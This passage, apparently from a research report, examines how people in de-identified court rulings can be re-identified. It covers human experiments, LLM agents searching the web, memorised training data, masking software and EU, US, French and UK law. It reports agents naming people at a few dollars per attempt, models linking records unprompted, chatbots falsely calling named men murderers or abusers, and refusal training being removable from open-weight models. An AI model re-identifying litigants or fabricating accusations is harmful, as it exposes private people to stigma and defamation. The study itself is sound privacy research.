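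Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023) ran a broader test in *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, asking 54 law students to de-anonymize 50 published civil and criminal rulings from German state courts. The rulings contained 484 masked strings, such as names, companies, cities, web addresses and dates. Several students worked on each ruling, each alone with a web browser, and had up to 35 minutes per ruling and no advice on how to proceed.

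The students reported solving 184 of the 484 strings. The researchers had no access to the original rulings, so they looked for public evidence for each answer and confirmed 120. The average attack took 33 minutes and cost about 7 euros in pay. These figures matter because the legal test for anonymity depends on how much effort re-identification would take. Four students chosen at random would together have found about 95% of the confirmed answers for a given ruling, at a cost of 28 euros.

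People's names made up 37% of the strings the students could have attacked and 24% of the confirmed solutions, but this does not mean that a quarter of litigants lost their anonymity. Based on the published shares, students given a masked personal name recovered it about 8% of the time, compared with about 19% for a masked city. The personal names also include those of lawyers and expert witnesses, who are often easier to find online than the parties.

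About half of the justifications for the confirmed solutions relied on an unmasked detail that fit only one person or thing. For example, a court might mask an athlete's name but leave in the athlete's fifth-place finish at a particular tournament. Students reported news sites as a source most often (23%), followed by the websites of people and organizations involved in the case (21%). Other rulings also helped, because lower and appeal courts sometimes masked the same case differently. In one case, a party had put the original ruling online.

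The Erlangen research group that develops automatic masking for German courts obtained a very different result. The group chose ten rulings from a local district court for their many risky quasi-identifiers. Evert reports that six people attacked the rulings, with the same limit of 35 minutes each, and identified no natural persons. The attackers did identify an insurance company from the format of a case reference, and a city from its rent index.

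| | Deuber and colleagues | Evert |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings | 50 published rulings, with a strong bias towards higher courts | 10 rulings from a local district court |
| Masking | Whatever each court had done | Careful masking by a research team |
| Personal names | 24% of the confirmed solutions | None recovered |
| Other successes | Companies, cities, authorities, web addresses and more | One insurer and one city |

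The time limit was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. The cases probably explain much of it, because some of the rulings the students attacked involved prominent people or had heavy press coverage, whereas a local court mostly hears disputes that no newspaper reports. The masking also differed, as many German courts had used people's real initials, which proved especially weak, while the Erlangen group had several annotators check every text.

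A second Erlangen test helps separate these explanations. The group took 17 rulings that earlier work had shown to be vulnerable, all from more prominent cases, and masked them again thoroughly. Attackers still succeeded on a small number, mostly because of press coverage. Better masking therefore seems to help even in prominent cases, but it cannot stop attackers from using news reports.

Ten rulings are also too few to show that ordinary cases are safe. If a quarter of local rulings were vulnerable to this kind of attack, a test of ten would still find none about 6% of the time.

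### Early tests with language models

The first large test of whether models can identify people in de-identified court rulings is now mainly of historical interest. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) asked models to name the masked people in 7,673 rulings that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court issued in 2019. The court, which knew the answers, checked the plausible guesses. Two small models trained on legal text identified the same person, and no other model identified anyone. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, was given only 50 of the rulings and declined to guess.

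The researchers then gave the models news articles about seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand. They collected roughly 100 articles for each case, mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones and had software pass the most relevant passages to the model. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, although it gave the full name of only one. It missed the two that the researchers had found easiest to identify.

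The two results are not directly comparable, because the researchers knew that an answer existed in the seven cases and had assembled the evidence, while nobody knows how many of the 7,673 people a perfect investigator could have found. The contrast does show that the models lacked information about the case, since GPT-4 could connect a ruling to a person once it had the right articles. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited the study for its finding that the risk was low in well-masked Swiss cases, but that finding applies to models without web search.

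*Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) came closer to a realistic attack on rulings. It tested a small model, Qwen3 4B, on 127 masked judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The model had to restore each masked string using a fixed collection of documents. One version of the collection contained legal reports, case summaries and synthetic articles about the cases. The other also contained the original, unmasked judgments.

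| Documents available to the model | Direct identifiers restored | Quasi-identifiers restored |
|---|---|---|
| General material about the cases | 6.6% | 16.2% |
| The original judgments as well | 81.5% | 55.2% |

These scores count only exact matches and come from the strongest version of the method. The second row is a worst case, but a plausible one, because unmasked or differently masked copies of a ruling sometimes reach the web. The first row is weak evidence of how current models would perform, because they are far larger and can search for documents themselves.

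### Agents that search the web

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine, over many steps. In 2026 several teams showed that agents can identify people from text that contains no names. None of the tests used court rulings.

Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real identities. They gave the agent a summary of each user's posts with the direct identifiers removed. They report that the agent correctly named 226 users, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At that price, running an agent over all 7,673 Swiss rulings would cost between about $8,000 and $31,000. But the researchers say these profiles were much easier to identify than most, since people who link their accounts to their names may not care much about anonymity.

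The newest test, from *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), uses 822 artificial interviews, each based on a real person who had taken part in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit and linked to a website. The five best model configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Standard software for masking names and places did not help much. In a sample of 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the person before masking, at least one model still did so in 85% after masking.

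The hardest step was finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the agents gave the right answer 91% of the time, but even the best agent retrieved the name for only 53% of the interviews. This suggests that people with little about them online are much harder to re-identify, and the same paper provides some evidence for this. Wen and Li examined 1,250 real, redacted interviews with professionals, who had not been selected for having public websites, and could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). They did not know the true identities, so some of those matches may be wrong, and the searches probably missed other people.

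*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also tested re-identification on Netflix film ratings rather than court rulings, without web search. Each model received two of a person's ratings, slightly altered, and had to find the matching record among 1,000 anonymous users. GPT-5 identified 79.2% of people and Claude 4.5 identified 53.3%. A classical matching method identified 56.0%, or 60.2% with a looser setting. With eight ratings, every method scored above 97%, so GPT-5's advantage was greatest when little information was available.

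The same team also tested web search. An agent identified 10 people from 40 old search histories, which the team had selected because the same places, jobs or interests kept appearing in them. It identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations.

Models can also identify people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues built pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one with identifying codes, that had exactly one person in common, and asked models an ordinary analytical question about the data. Claude 4.5 connected the person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases, while GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. A researcher who asks a model to compare rulings with news reports for a harmless purpose might get names in the same way. Instructing the models to protect privacy greatly reduced these identifications. In Wen and Li's web tests, a similar instruction cut average accuracy from 75% to 22%, but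 the model had already retrieved the name in more than a third of the cases where it withheld it.

No published study seems to have repeated the Swiss experiment, or any test on masked rulings, with a current agent that searches the web. The 2026 results are a good reason to distrust the 2023 finding of minimal risk, but they can't be used to calculate a new figure for rulings. People reveal a great deal about their careers in interviews and forum posts, and much of it also appears on their own websites. A ruling on a rent dispute may contain almost no such information. But rulings also describe dated, unusual events of the kind newspapers report. A court could test the risk directly and fairly easily, because it knows who the masked people are.

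### Names recalled from training data

A model can also identify someone from memory, without inference. The US and Chinese corpora name many parties, so a model trained on them may memorize who did what. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes three forms of memorization, which Verrin's case can illustrate.

| Form of memorization | What the user provides | What the model adds |
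|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The exact words that precede his address in the ruling | The address |
| Associative | His name and a question about where he lives | The address |
| Extractable | A general request for addresses | His address, among others |

Extractable memorization is the most worrying kind for the public, because a user who has never heard of Verrin could come across his details. Associative memorization is more useful to someone who is already looking for him.

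*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) measured a closely related risk, which it calls reconstruction. An attacker has the masked version of a text and uses a model that was trained on the unmasked version to recover the missing details. On a dataset of law cases, GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, restored up to 18% of the masked personal details, according to the summary in *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023). Larger models tended to reveal more.

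Reconstruction matters whenever a court masks a ruling after publishing it. For example, the criminal rulings that Chinese courts took offline are still in any corpus downloaded before then. A model trained on such a corpus could in principle fill in details that the courts have since hidden.

*Hubble* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on data with sensitive text inserted, including human rights rulings. The risk of memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, and the models could forget sensitive text that no longer appeared in training. A routine theft ruling that appears once among billions of documents is therefore unlikely to stay in a model word for word. The risk is higher for a notorious case, because hundreds of articles and later rulings may repeat the defendant's name. Mid-training on rulings also raises the risk, because each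 ruling makes up a larger share of the text.

Models can also identify people using only what they learned in training. Three of the models that Wen and Li tested named the right person in 15% to 28% of interviews without web search. All three are open-weight, so anyone can run them privately. Blocking an agent's access to the web would therefore protect some people but leave the best-known ones exposed.

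### Crimes attached to the wrong person

Sometimes the model's answer is false. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who had never faced a criminal charge. When Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which would have made it more believable to anyone who knew him slightly.

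Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on criminal trials for years. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described him as a child abuser, a fraudster and an escaped psychiatric patient, all descriptions of people in the stories he had covered. The system seems to have treated him as the culprit because his name appeared repeatedly next to descriptions of these crimes.

Training on de-identified rulings could lead a model to wrongly connect judges or lawyers with crimes, because it may learn which names occur near which crimes. Swiss rulings, for example, name the judges but mask the parties, so a judge's name may be the only one in a text about a violent crime. No published study seems to have measured whether training on rulings has this effect, but a developer could easily check by asking the trained model about a sample of judges and lawyers.

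Re-identification attempts also produce false accusations. The law students in the German experiment reported an average confidence of 5.4 out of 6 in the solutions they considered probable. The researchers could check 294 of those individual answers and could not confirm 32 of them. In the Erlangen test, the attackers settled on a real family with the same surname as the one in the text, and on press reports of a similar accident whose date was off by exactly one month.

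Agents also name the wrong people. In Wen and Li's tests, only 18% to 45% of the names proposed by six of the strongest models with web search were right. Of the names these models marked high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were right, so the labels are useful, but they are not always reliable. Without web search, the accuracy of "very high" answers from one of the models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, fell from 99% to 55%.

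The danger of naming the wrong person grows when someone searches many rulings in which few people are identifiable. The agent in the Hacker News test named the wrong person for 7.4% of users. Suppose an agent with the same error rate processes 10,000 rulings, and only 100 of them contain enough information to identify anybody. If it correctly identifies 67 of those 100 people, it will also name about 740 people wrongly, so only one identification in twelve will be correct. A stricter confidence threshold would remove many of the errors, but a careless user might not apply one. In the accident case, a different veterinarian who has twins and a website could be blamed for exaggerating an injury, while the woman in the ruling suffers no harm.

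### Who is exposed

People whose cases reached the press are most at risk. News reports were the most common source in the German experiment, accounted for most of the successes in the second Erlangen test, and supplied the missing information for GPT-4 in Switzerland. The harm can be serious. Nyffenegger and colleagues note that at least 18 people in Switzerland applied to change their names over about a decade after someone re-identified them as convicts, which points to careless media coverage. The press may have already published the name, but a ruling adds details that no article contained, such as a medical history or a psychiatric assessment. An agent that links the ruling to the article makes those details searchable under the person's name.

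Professionals and small businesses are probably the next most exposed group, even if no journalist wrote about their case. A surgeon, an expert witness or the owner of a specialized workshop usually has a website that includes several of the details in a ruling. The people in the 2026 agent tests are much more like this group than like the average tenant or employee.

The limited evidence suggests that ordinary litigants are fairly safe from re-identification by strangers. The only direct test on such people used the ten Erlangen rulings and human attackers. The low match rate in the real interviews is consistent with that test's result, although the participants were professionals, not litigants. Neither test covers people who already know the litigant. A neighbor, colleague or former partner may recognize someone without a model, from two or three details that appear nowhere online.

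Masking protects ordinary people against the most common kind of search, such as an employer looking up a job applicant by name. *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025) explains that Dutch rulings cannot be searched by individuals' names because the courts replace them with words such as "plaintiff" and "defendant".

Language models may weaken this protection, because they can search by description. Lermen and colleagues started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system found 45% of them when set so that 99% of its matches were correct. An employer could try to compare a CV with a collection of rulings in a similar way. This would probably work much less well, since few rulings contain as much about a person as years of forum posts, but nobody has published a test.

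Even a low risk per ruling adds up. If Germany published all of the roughly 1.5 million rulings its courts issue each year, and a stranger could identify a person in one of every thousand, that would be 1,500 rulings a year. The risk can also grow after publication, because a litigant who is unknown today may later run for office, open a business or appear in a news story, and the ruling will still be in corpora that developers downloaded years earlier.

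## How rulings are de-identified, and what data protection law asks of model builders

Courts in most of continental Europe, and in countries such as South Korea, mask identifying details in their rulings before publishing them. Whoever does the masking has to decide which words to hide and what to put in their place. The choice of replacement affects how easily a reader can undo the masking and how useful the ruling is as training text.

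### Five ways to mask one sentence

The table shows a sentence from Verrin's case, with an address and his colleague's name added.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| None | On 3 November Tomas Verrin, of 8 Mill Lane, Ostrey, took Lena Orsk's keys from a locker. |
| Deletion | On ███ ███, of ███, took ███'s keys from a locker. |
| True initials | On 3 November T.V., of 8 M. Lane, O., took L.O.'s keys from a locker. |
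| Random initials | On 3 November K.B., of 5 R. Lane, F., took D.S.'s keys from a locker. |
| Role labels | On DATE-1 the defendant, of ADDRESS-1, took the victim's keys from a locker. |
| Realistic substitutes | On 17 November Jonas Feld, of 5 Station Road, Welmouth, took Clara Winter's keys from a locker. |

Deletion reveals the least identifying information of any method, but it also damages the text the most. Every gap looks the same, so in a fraud case with a dozen victims a reader could not tell who paid whom. A model trained on such text would have few examples from which to learn to keep track of people, and might learn to leave gaps in its output.

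True initials are easy to read but make people much easier to identify. In the road accident case, about 250 women fit the description if the court left out the claimant's occupation. There are 676 possible pairs of initials, and if all were equally common, publishing hers would cut the expected number of matches to 0.4. Evert notes that in Deuber and colleagues' experiment, German courts had used initials about as often as complete omissions, but initials were almost four times as common among the confirmed solutions. Some German courts were still dismissing lawsuits over poor masking because they considered initials sufficient.

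Random initials remove most of this leak, although they can preserve the form of a name, such as a shop called "D&B". Readers also can't tell random initials from real ones, so they may suspect an innocent person who has those initials.

Role labels show who did what, but choosing them takes judgment because a label such as "the fifth-placed athlete" would identify someone by itself. Deuber and colleagues therefore recommend plain suppression if software does the masking.

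Realistic substitutes produce natural prose, which Evert considers suitable input for language models. They also hide any real names the software misses. A reader who sees "Verrin" on a page of black bars knows the name is real, but among substitutes it looks like another invented name. However, an invented name may belong to a real person, who then appears in a criminal ruling. Very common names are probably safest, because few readers would connect them with a particular person.

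Software that replaces each date in a ruling at random could destroy facts that matter to the case, such as Verrin's confession on the day of his arrest, on which his appeal depends. Moving every date by the same number of days preserves the intervals between them, and moving them all by the same number of whole weeks also preserves the weekdays.

For mid-training, substitutes seem the best choice, as long as the developer discards the list linking them to the real names. Role labels are a good alternative for worked examples, where the model mainly needs to follow the parties' roles. But the ruling elsewhere mentions Verrin's job as a night porter at Ostrey's only hospital, and none of the five methods hides that detail unless someone first notices that it could identify him.

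### How software finds the words to mask

Masking software usually relies on named entity recognition, in which a model labels each token as part of a name, part of an address or neither. Neighboring tokens with the same label form a span, such as "8 Mill Lane, Ostrey", and the software suggests a replacement for it. A person then accepts or rejects each suggestion and looks for anything the software missed. Whether a word needs masking often depends on context. Niklaus and colleagues point out that in Swiss rulings, "Zurich" needs masking in the name of the Zurich Insurance Group but not when it means the city.

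Paralegals at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court de-identify rulings with a program called Anom2, which suggests terms to mask in a list beside the ruling. To improve it, Niklaus and colleagues trained models on 119,156 of the court's rulings, using the paralegals' earlier masking as the correct answers. A general multilingual model found 83.76% of the items that needed masking (its recall), while a model that had first trained on Swiss legal text found 92.57%.

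The improvement may matter less in practice than these figures suggest. The models process one sentence at a time, so they can detect a name in one sentence and miss it in the next. The court's program compensates by masking each detected term everywhere it appears in the ruling. The table shows how this affects recall and precision (the share of masked items that needed masking).

| Model | Recall, sentence by sentence | Recall, whole ruling | Precision, whole ruling |
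|---|---|---|---|
| General multilingual | 83.76% | 94.95% | 85.85% |
| Trained on Swiss law | 92.57% | 94.85% | 83.13% |

With this step, the legal training did not improve recall. The step also lowers precision, because a program that masks "Zurich" in the insurer's name will then mask the city too. The researchers did not measure how many of the remaining 5% the paralegals catch.

The Erlangen group hopes to do without a human checker, because it sees full automation as the only way to publish all of Germany's 1.5 million rulings a year. Evert argues that this requires a recall above 99% for direct identifiers, and that an ordinary test set can't measure recall that high. If its annotators missed 3% of the identifiers, the test set can't distinguish 98% recall from 99%. Four annotators therefore marked each ruling independently, and two more people settled the differences.

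In 2021, standard tools found at most 16% of the passages that needed masking in tenancy rulings on this test, and at most 42% of the riskiest ones. Three years later, a model trained on the group's own data found 98.9% of the direct identifiers (people's names, addresses and license plates) in tenancy cases and 99.1% in traffic cases.

Those rulings came from district courts. The group also tested the model on rulings from a higher regional court in eleven areas of law, then trained it further on rulings from that court.

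| Court and area of law | Recall of direct identifiers | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| District court, tenancy | 98.90% | 99.23% |
| District court, traffic | 99.11% | 99.34% |
| Higher court, traffic accidents | 98.72% | 100% |
| Higher court, family | 92.81% | 92.16% |
| Higher court, intellectual property | 91.74% | 93.91% |
| Higher court, all eleven areas | 96.98% | 97.69% |

The family law result is the most worrying, because these rulings often discuss children and the further training did not help. But the higher-court collection has only 362 rulings, so a few unusual names can change a score by several points.

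Even in German district court rulings, the model found and correctly labeled only 65% of the quasi-identifiers. Evert is therefore too optimistic in calling automatic masking of German rulings a solved task, provided that developers train on a narrow area of law with a large, accurate dataset. Human annotators often disagree about quasi-identifiers too, so part of the problem is that nobody has defined exactly what to look for.

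Korean researchers face a different obstacle, because the law prevents them from seeing unmasked rulings. Hahm, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-DeID*, started with 4,500 criminal rulings that courts had already masked. Eight annotators labeled 27,402 placeholders by the type of detail each had replaced, such as a Korean name or a restaurant. Software then filled the placeholders with realistic entries, many from government licensing databases, and changed the entries in each round of training. This gave the researchers unmasked text in which they knew what needed hiding.

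The largest Thunder-DeID model had an F1 score of 0.9910 for identifying tokens that needed masking, and 0.8974 for also classifying them by type using 595 labels. The Korean courts' tool reportedly had an overall accuracy of 8 to 15% between 2019 and 2025, although this was probably measured differently.

Thunder-DeID's scores may not hold on real rulings, because software also refilled the test text, which could lack the misspellings and oddities of an original. The model also learned from what officials chose to mask, so it may repeat their omissions. Those choices can be subtle. Korean officials normally leave the names of public institutions visible, but in one ruling they masked the name of a prison where the defendant and the victim had both worked as officers. This example shows why named entity recognition alone is often insufficient for legal documents, as found by a review cited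 in *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization*.

### How many rulings would leak

A recall of 99% is less reassuring for a ruling that contains many identifiers. If the software misses each one independently of the others,

share of rulings with at least one miss = 1 − recall^n

where n is the number of direct identifiers in a ruling. With ten identifiers and 99% recall, the share is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Across 1.5 million rulings a year, that is about 143,000 rulings.

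| Recall | Rulings with at least one miss | Number out of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 26.3% | 394,000 |
| 99% | 9.6% | 143,000 |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 15,000 |

The top row is close to the Erlangen model's overall result at the higher court before further training.

Ten identifiers per ruling may be too low an estimate. The Erlangen district court test contained 2,831 direct identifiers, counting repeated mentions, in what appears to be a quarter of 570 rulings, or about 20 per ruling. With 20 identifiers per ruling and 99% recall, 18% of rulings, or about 273,000 a year, would contain at least one missed identifier.

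Misses tend to cluster within a ruling. In the Erlangen test, the software missed a witness's surname, Weise, which is also an ordinary German word meaning "manner", seven times in the same ruling. With ten identifiers per ruling and 99% recall, the software would miss 150,000 identifiers a year, but if the misses always came in groups of seven, they would affect only about 21,000 rulings. Many misses are also harmless, such as an address that the software split in two but still masked.

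The calculation therefore gives a rough scale rather than a forecast, and it leaves out quasi-identifiers. A human checker who caught nine in ten of the missed identifiers would raise recall from 99% to 99.9%, but checking every ruling would bring back much of the work that automation is supposed to remove.

### What developers can do after the court has finished

Developers can add their own filters before training. Henderson and colleagues used Pile of Law to learn such filters from the practice of US courts and agencies, which name most people but make exceptions. Federal court rules, for example, generally allow filings to give only a child's initials and only the year of a person's birth. The researchers trained a small classifier on immigration decisions with the names hidden, to predict from the surrounding paragraph whether the decision would use a pseudonym.

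A filter like this can mask a name in an account of persecution and leave one in a contract dispute. It is more selective than a program that removes every name, but it also reproduces the norms of the institution that supplied its examples. A German court, for example, would normally mask the name in the contract dispute too.

Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of a text, reduces the risk that a model will memorize it. Rulings require more than a search for identical files, because an appeal court often repeats facts from the earlier decision, and different sources may hold masked and unmasked copies of the same case. A program that keeps one copy at random may keep the unmasked one, so it would be better to compare the copies and keep the most thoroughly masked.

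Developers can also train a model to refuse to identify people. A blanket refusal would be unworkable in common-law countries, where lawyers cite precedents by the parties' names. The model would have to cite State v. Amsel, for example, but decline to say where Amsel lives. This training also leaves the information in the model's parameters, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train the refusals away.

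Removal on request has a similar weakness. A developer can delete a ruling from the corpus and block a name in the model's answers, but what the model has already learned may remain until the developer retrains it. People involved in cases at the European Court of Human Rights can ask the court to anonymize a judgment after publication, so *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) leaves out judgments released after 2018.

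### Why differential privacy fits rulings badly

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a model. For every possible result of training, it requires that

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

where ε sets the strength of the protection and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Smaller values protect people better. With ε = 1, including a record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. To achieve this, training software usually limits the influence of each example on the parameters and adds random noise.

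The guarantee covers a single record, but a person's case may produce several. If Verrin appears in four rulings, from the first trial to a final appeal, the combined limit for all four is e^4, or about 55 times. A developer could treat all his rulings as one record, but would first have to work out which masked rulings concern the same person, and doing so is a form of re-identification.

Differential privacy also conflicts with how precedent works, because it limits how much a model can learn from any one ruling, and in a common-law country a single ruling can change the law. The model could still learn a famous precedent from the thousands of later rulings that discuss it, but it might miss a recent one that matters just as much. The protection is also incomplete. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* found that models trained with sentence-level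 differential privacy still leaked about 3% of personal details.

### When the law treats a ruling as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person and exempts anonymous information. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the regulation, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. German courts use a similar test. Evert explains that masking succeeds if re-identification would take unreasonable effort.

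The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a detailed account of the test in July 2026. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) state that the chance of identification need not be zero but must be insignificant in practice. The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October.

This standard will often be hard to meet for published rulings. The EDPB cites OC v Commission, in which the EU Court of Justice considered whether a press release contained personal data. Because the release was meant for journalists, the Court took account of what a skilled investigative journalist could find out. The same journalists can read a ruling on a public website, as can neighbors and colleagues who already know some of the facts.

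The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster. The agents described earlier cost a few dollars per attempt, which makes it harder to argue that re-identification takes unreasonable effort. If the chance of identification is no longer insignificant, anonymous data becomes personal again. A corpus that met the test in 2023 may therefore fail it now, even though its text is the same.

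One identifiable person can also affect the status of a whole corpus, because the EDPB treats the entire dataset as containing personal data unless the developer handles the personal and anonymous parts separately. If each ruling had ten identifiers and masking caught 99% of them, a corpus of 50 rulings would have a 99% chance of containing at least one miss. A developer who collects thousands of automatically masked rulings should therefore assume that the GDPR applies.

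Under the EDPB's guidelines, people don't count as identified if an attacker produces many possible identifications and cannot tell which are right. This exception could cover a crude search that is right one time in twelve, but not an agent that can reliably mark its best answers.

### What EDPS v SRB changed

The EU Court of Justice clarified in EDPS v SRB (September 2025) that the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), lists the case among the rulings behind the new guidelines.

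The Court held that the answer depends on whether the organization holding the data has reasonable means of identifying the people in it. But the Court rejected the agency's argument that the agency had no duty to tell people about a recipient who could not identify them. That duty arose when the agency collected the comments, and the agency could identify the writers.

A court that keeps the original of Verrin's ruling is in a similar position to the agency. The masked version remains personal data for the court, but it could be anonymous for a developer without reasonable means of identifying Verrin. As the EDPB interprets the case law, data becomes personal for an organization that is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify the people in it. A developer that keeps its corpus private therefore has a better argument that the data is anonymous than one that publishes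 it or shares it with other researchers.

### When the law treats a model as anonymous

The EDPB applied the same reasoning to AI models in a December 2024 opinion. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract that data from it or obtain it through ordinary questions. National regulators decide this case by case, using evidence such as how the developer filtered the training data and how well the model resists attacks. In Euronews (2024), Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of the digital rights group EDRi warned that giving national authorities so much discretion could lead to inconsistent enforcement.

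The draft anonymisation guidelines also separate general knowledge from personal data by comparing what someone can infer about a person with and without that person's record in the original data. Suppose a model predicts that a same-day confession shortens a theft sentence. If a copy trained without Verrin's ruling makes the same prediction, the prediction doesn't depend on his data. If only the copy trained on his ruling can complete "Tomas Verrin, of" with his address, the address is personal data that the model has retained. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison. Training two large models to check one person would be impractical.

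A developer that processes personal data needs a legal basis. Under the December 2024 opinion, a developer may rely on a legitimate interest, such as building a useful product, if the processing is necessary and people's rights don't outweigh that interest. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, using it later may also be unlawful, unless the finished model is anonymous.

For criminal rulings, Article 10 of the GDPR also allows the processing of data about criminal convictions only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. A legitimate interest alone therefore does not justify training on rulings in which people are identifiable, such as Verrin's. Whether a national law on open court data also authorizes AI training depends on its wording.

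### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data rules. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have put many masked rulings outside the GDPR for developers. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) that EU governments rejected this change in the joint Council position they agreed on 21 October 2026. They also proposed standards for pseudonymization, which means replacing identifiers while someone keeps the information needed to restore them.

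EU governments proposed easier rules for AI training. Companies with a legitimate interest could train on personal data without pseudonymizing it, and people could object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). This largely confirms the legal basis that the EDPB had already accepted. In *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"*, the privacy group noyb argues that the proposal creates "massive loopholes for AI".

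A right to object may do little for people whose names are masked in rulings. Verrin is unlikely to know that a developer used his case, and the developer may be unable to find it without his real name. The law has not changed yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions must then negotiate a final text.

### The United States, France and the United Kingdom

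Other rules leave more information in the ruling or control what people do with it.

| Country | Parties | Judges | Limits on analysis by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Named, with exceptions | Named | No general limit |
| France | Masked | Usually named | A ban on profiling judges |
| United Kingdom | Named, with exceptions | Named | A license for computational analysis |

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, and its constitution strongly protects the publication of court records. In Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state could not penalize a broadcaster for accurately reporting a rape victim's name from public court records. State privacy laws tend to exempt information from public government records. A US developer can therefore train fairly freely on rulings that name litigants, and the main protection for litigants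 is the court's decision to seal a file or allow a pseudonym.

France masks the parties in rulings. For judges and court clerks, a law of March 2019 instead prohibits anyone from reusing their identities to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The ban covers reuse that has this effect as well as reuse with this purpose, so a developer could break it without intending to. Removing judges' names before training is the obvious precaution.

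Supporters of the ban fear that companies would rank judges, pressure them or help litigants avoid them. But the ban also protects judges whose decisions are inconsistent, and people harmed by that inconsistency need evidence of it. Research on anonymized judges, such as Zambrano's, can show that judges differ without revealing which ones are unusually harsh.

The UK controls bulk analysis of court rulings. Its National Archives publishes rulings on a free website, Find Case Law, under a license that lets people copy and reuse them. That license does not cover computational analysis, so developers who want to search or process the collection in bulk must apply for a separate one. It is free, but they must explain what they plan to do. This arrangement lets the public read named rulings while officials keep some control over large-scale use. It can't protect rulings that someone has already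 copied, and it gives officials influence over who may study the courts.

### Open justice and the people in the rulings

The case for publishing names is strongest when readers need to check the court or the parties. A journalist can't discover that a judge favored a friend without knowing who the parties were. Names also reveal patterns across cases, such as a landlord who repeatedly keeps deposits or an employer who keeps losing discrimination cases. The GDPR doesn't protect companies as such, although German courts often mask their names under other laws. Deuber and colleagues recommend masking company names too, because these can help identify the people involved, but this would hide the repeat offenders the public has most reason to know about.

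The case for privacy is strong because many people who appear in rulings did not choose to be there. Victims and witnesses have little control over what a court records about them, and a tenant may have to reveal an illness to keep a home. Publicity could discourage people from bringing valid claims. A newspaper report of a conviction used to become hard to find after a few years, but a searchable ruling can remain easy to find indefinitely.

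Strict masking can also work against open justice by limiting what courts publish. Hahm and colleagues describe manual masking as a major cause of delay in South Korea, and its cost helps explain why Germany publishes so few rulings. Better software could therefore help courts both protect privacy and publish more, provided that they accept some errors, since a court that insists on no leaks at all will publish very little.

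Training a model requires much less personal information than holding a court to account. To learn that a same-day confession shortens a theft sentence, a model needs the dates and the reasons, but not Verrin's name or the town's. Developers can therefore mask training text more heavily than the published rulings, even in countries where courts name everyone. When a lawyer needs the exact wording or the parties' names, a retrieval system can supply the official ruling, which the court can still correct or mask later.

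## Judicial certainty and its imitation by models

Masking a ruling changes who appears in it but leaves the judge's tone untouched. The argument that models will pick up unwarranted confidence from that tone has four steps:

1. Judges write rulings to justify a result, and they leave out most of their doubts.
2. Language models learn to continue text in the manner of their training text.
3. Later training rewards models for matching the court's outcome or for sounding like an expert.
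4. Models therefore state contested law as though it were settled.

The argument is plausible, but it probably blames the rulings too much. Training a model to predict the next word preserves more information about disagreement than the tone of the text suggests, though the rewards used later in training can remove it.

### How judges write away doubt

A judge has to decide even when the two sides are almost equally convincing. Civil courts in common-law countries usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a judge who is 55% convinced finds for the claimant and treats the claim as fact. In the English case In re B (2008), Lord Hoffmann compared this to a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1. Judges write rulings in a firm tone because a ruling ends the dispute and the loser must obey it, however sure the judge was.

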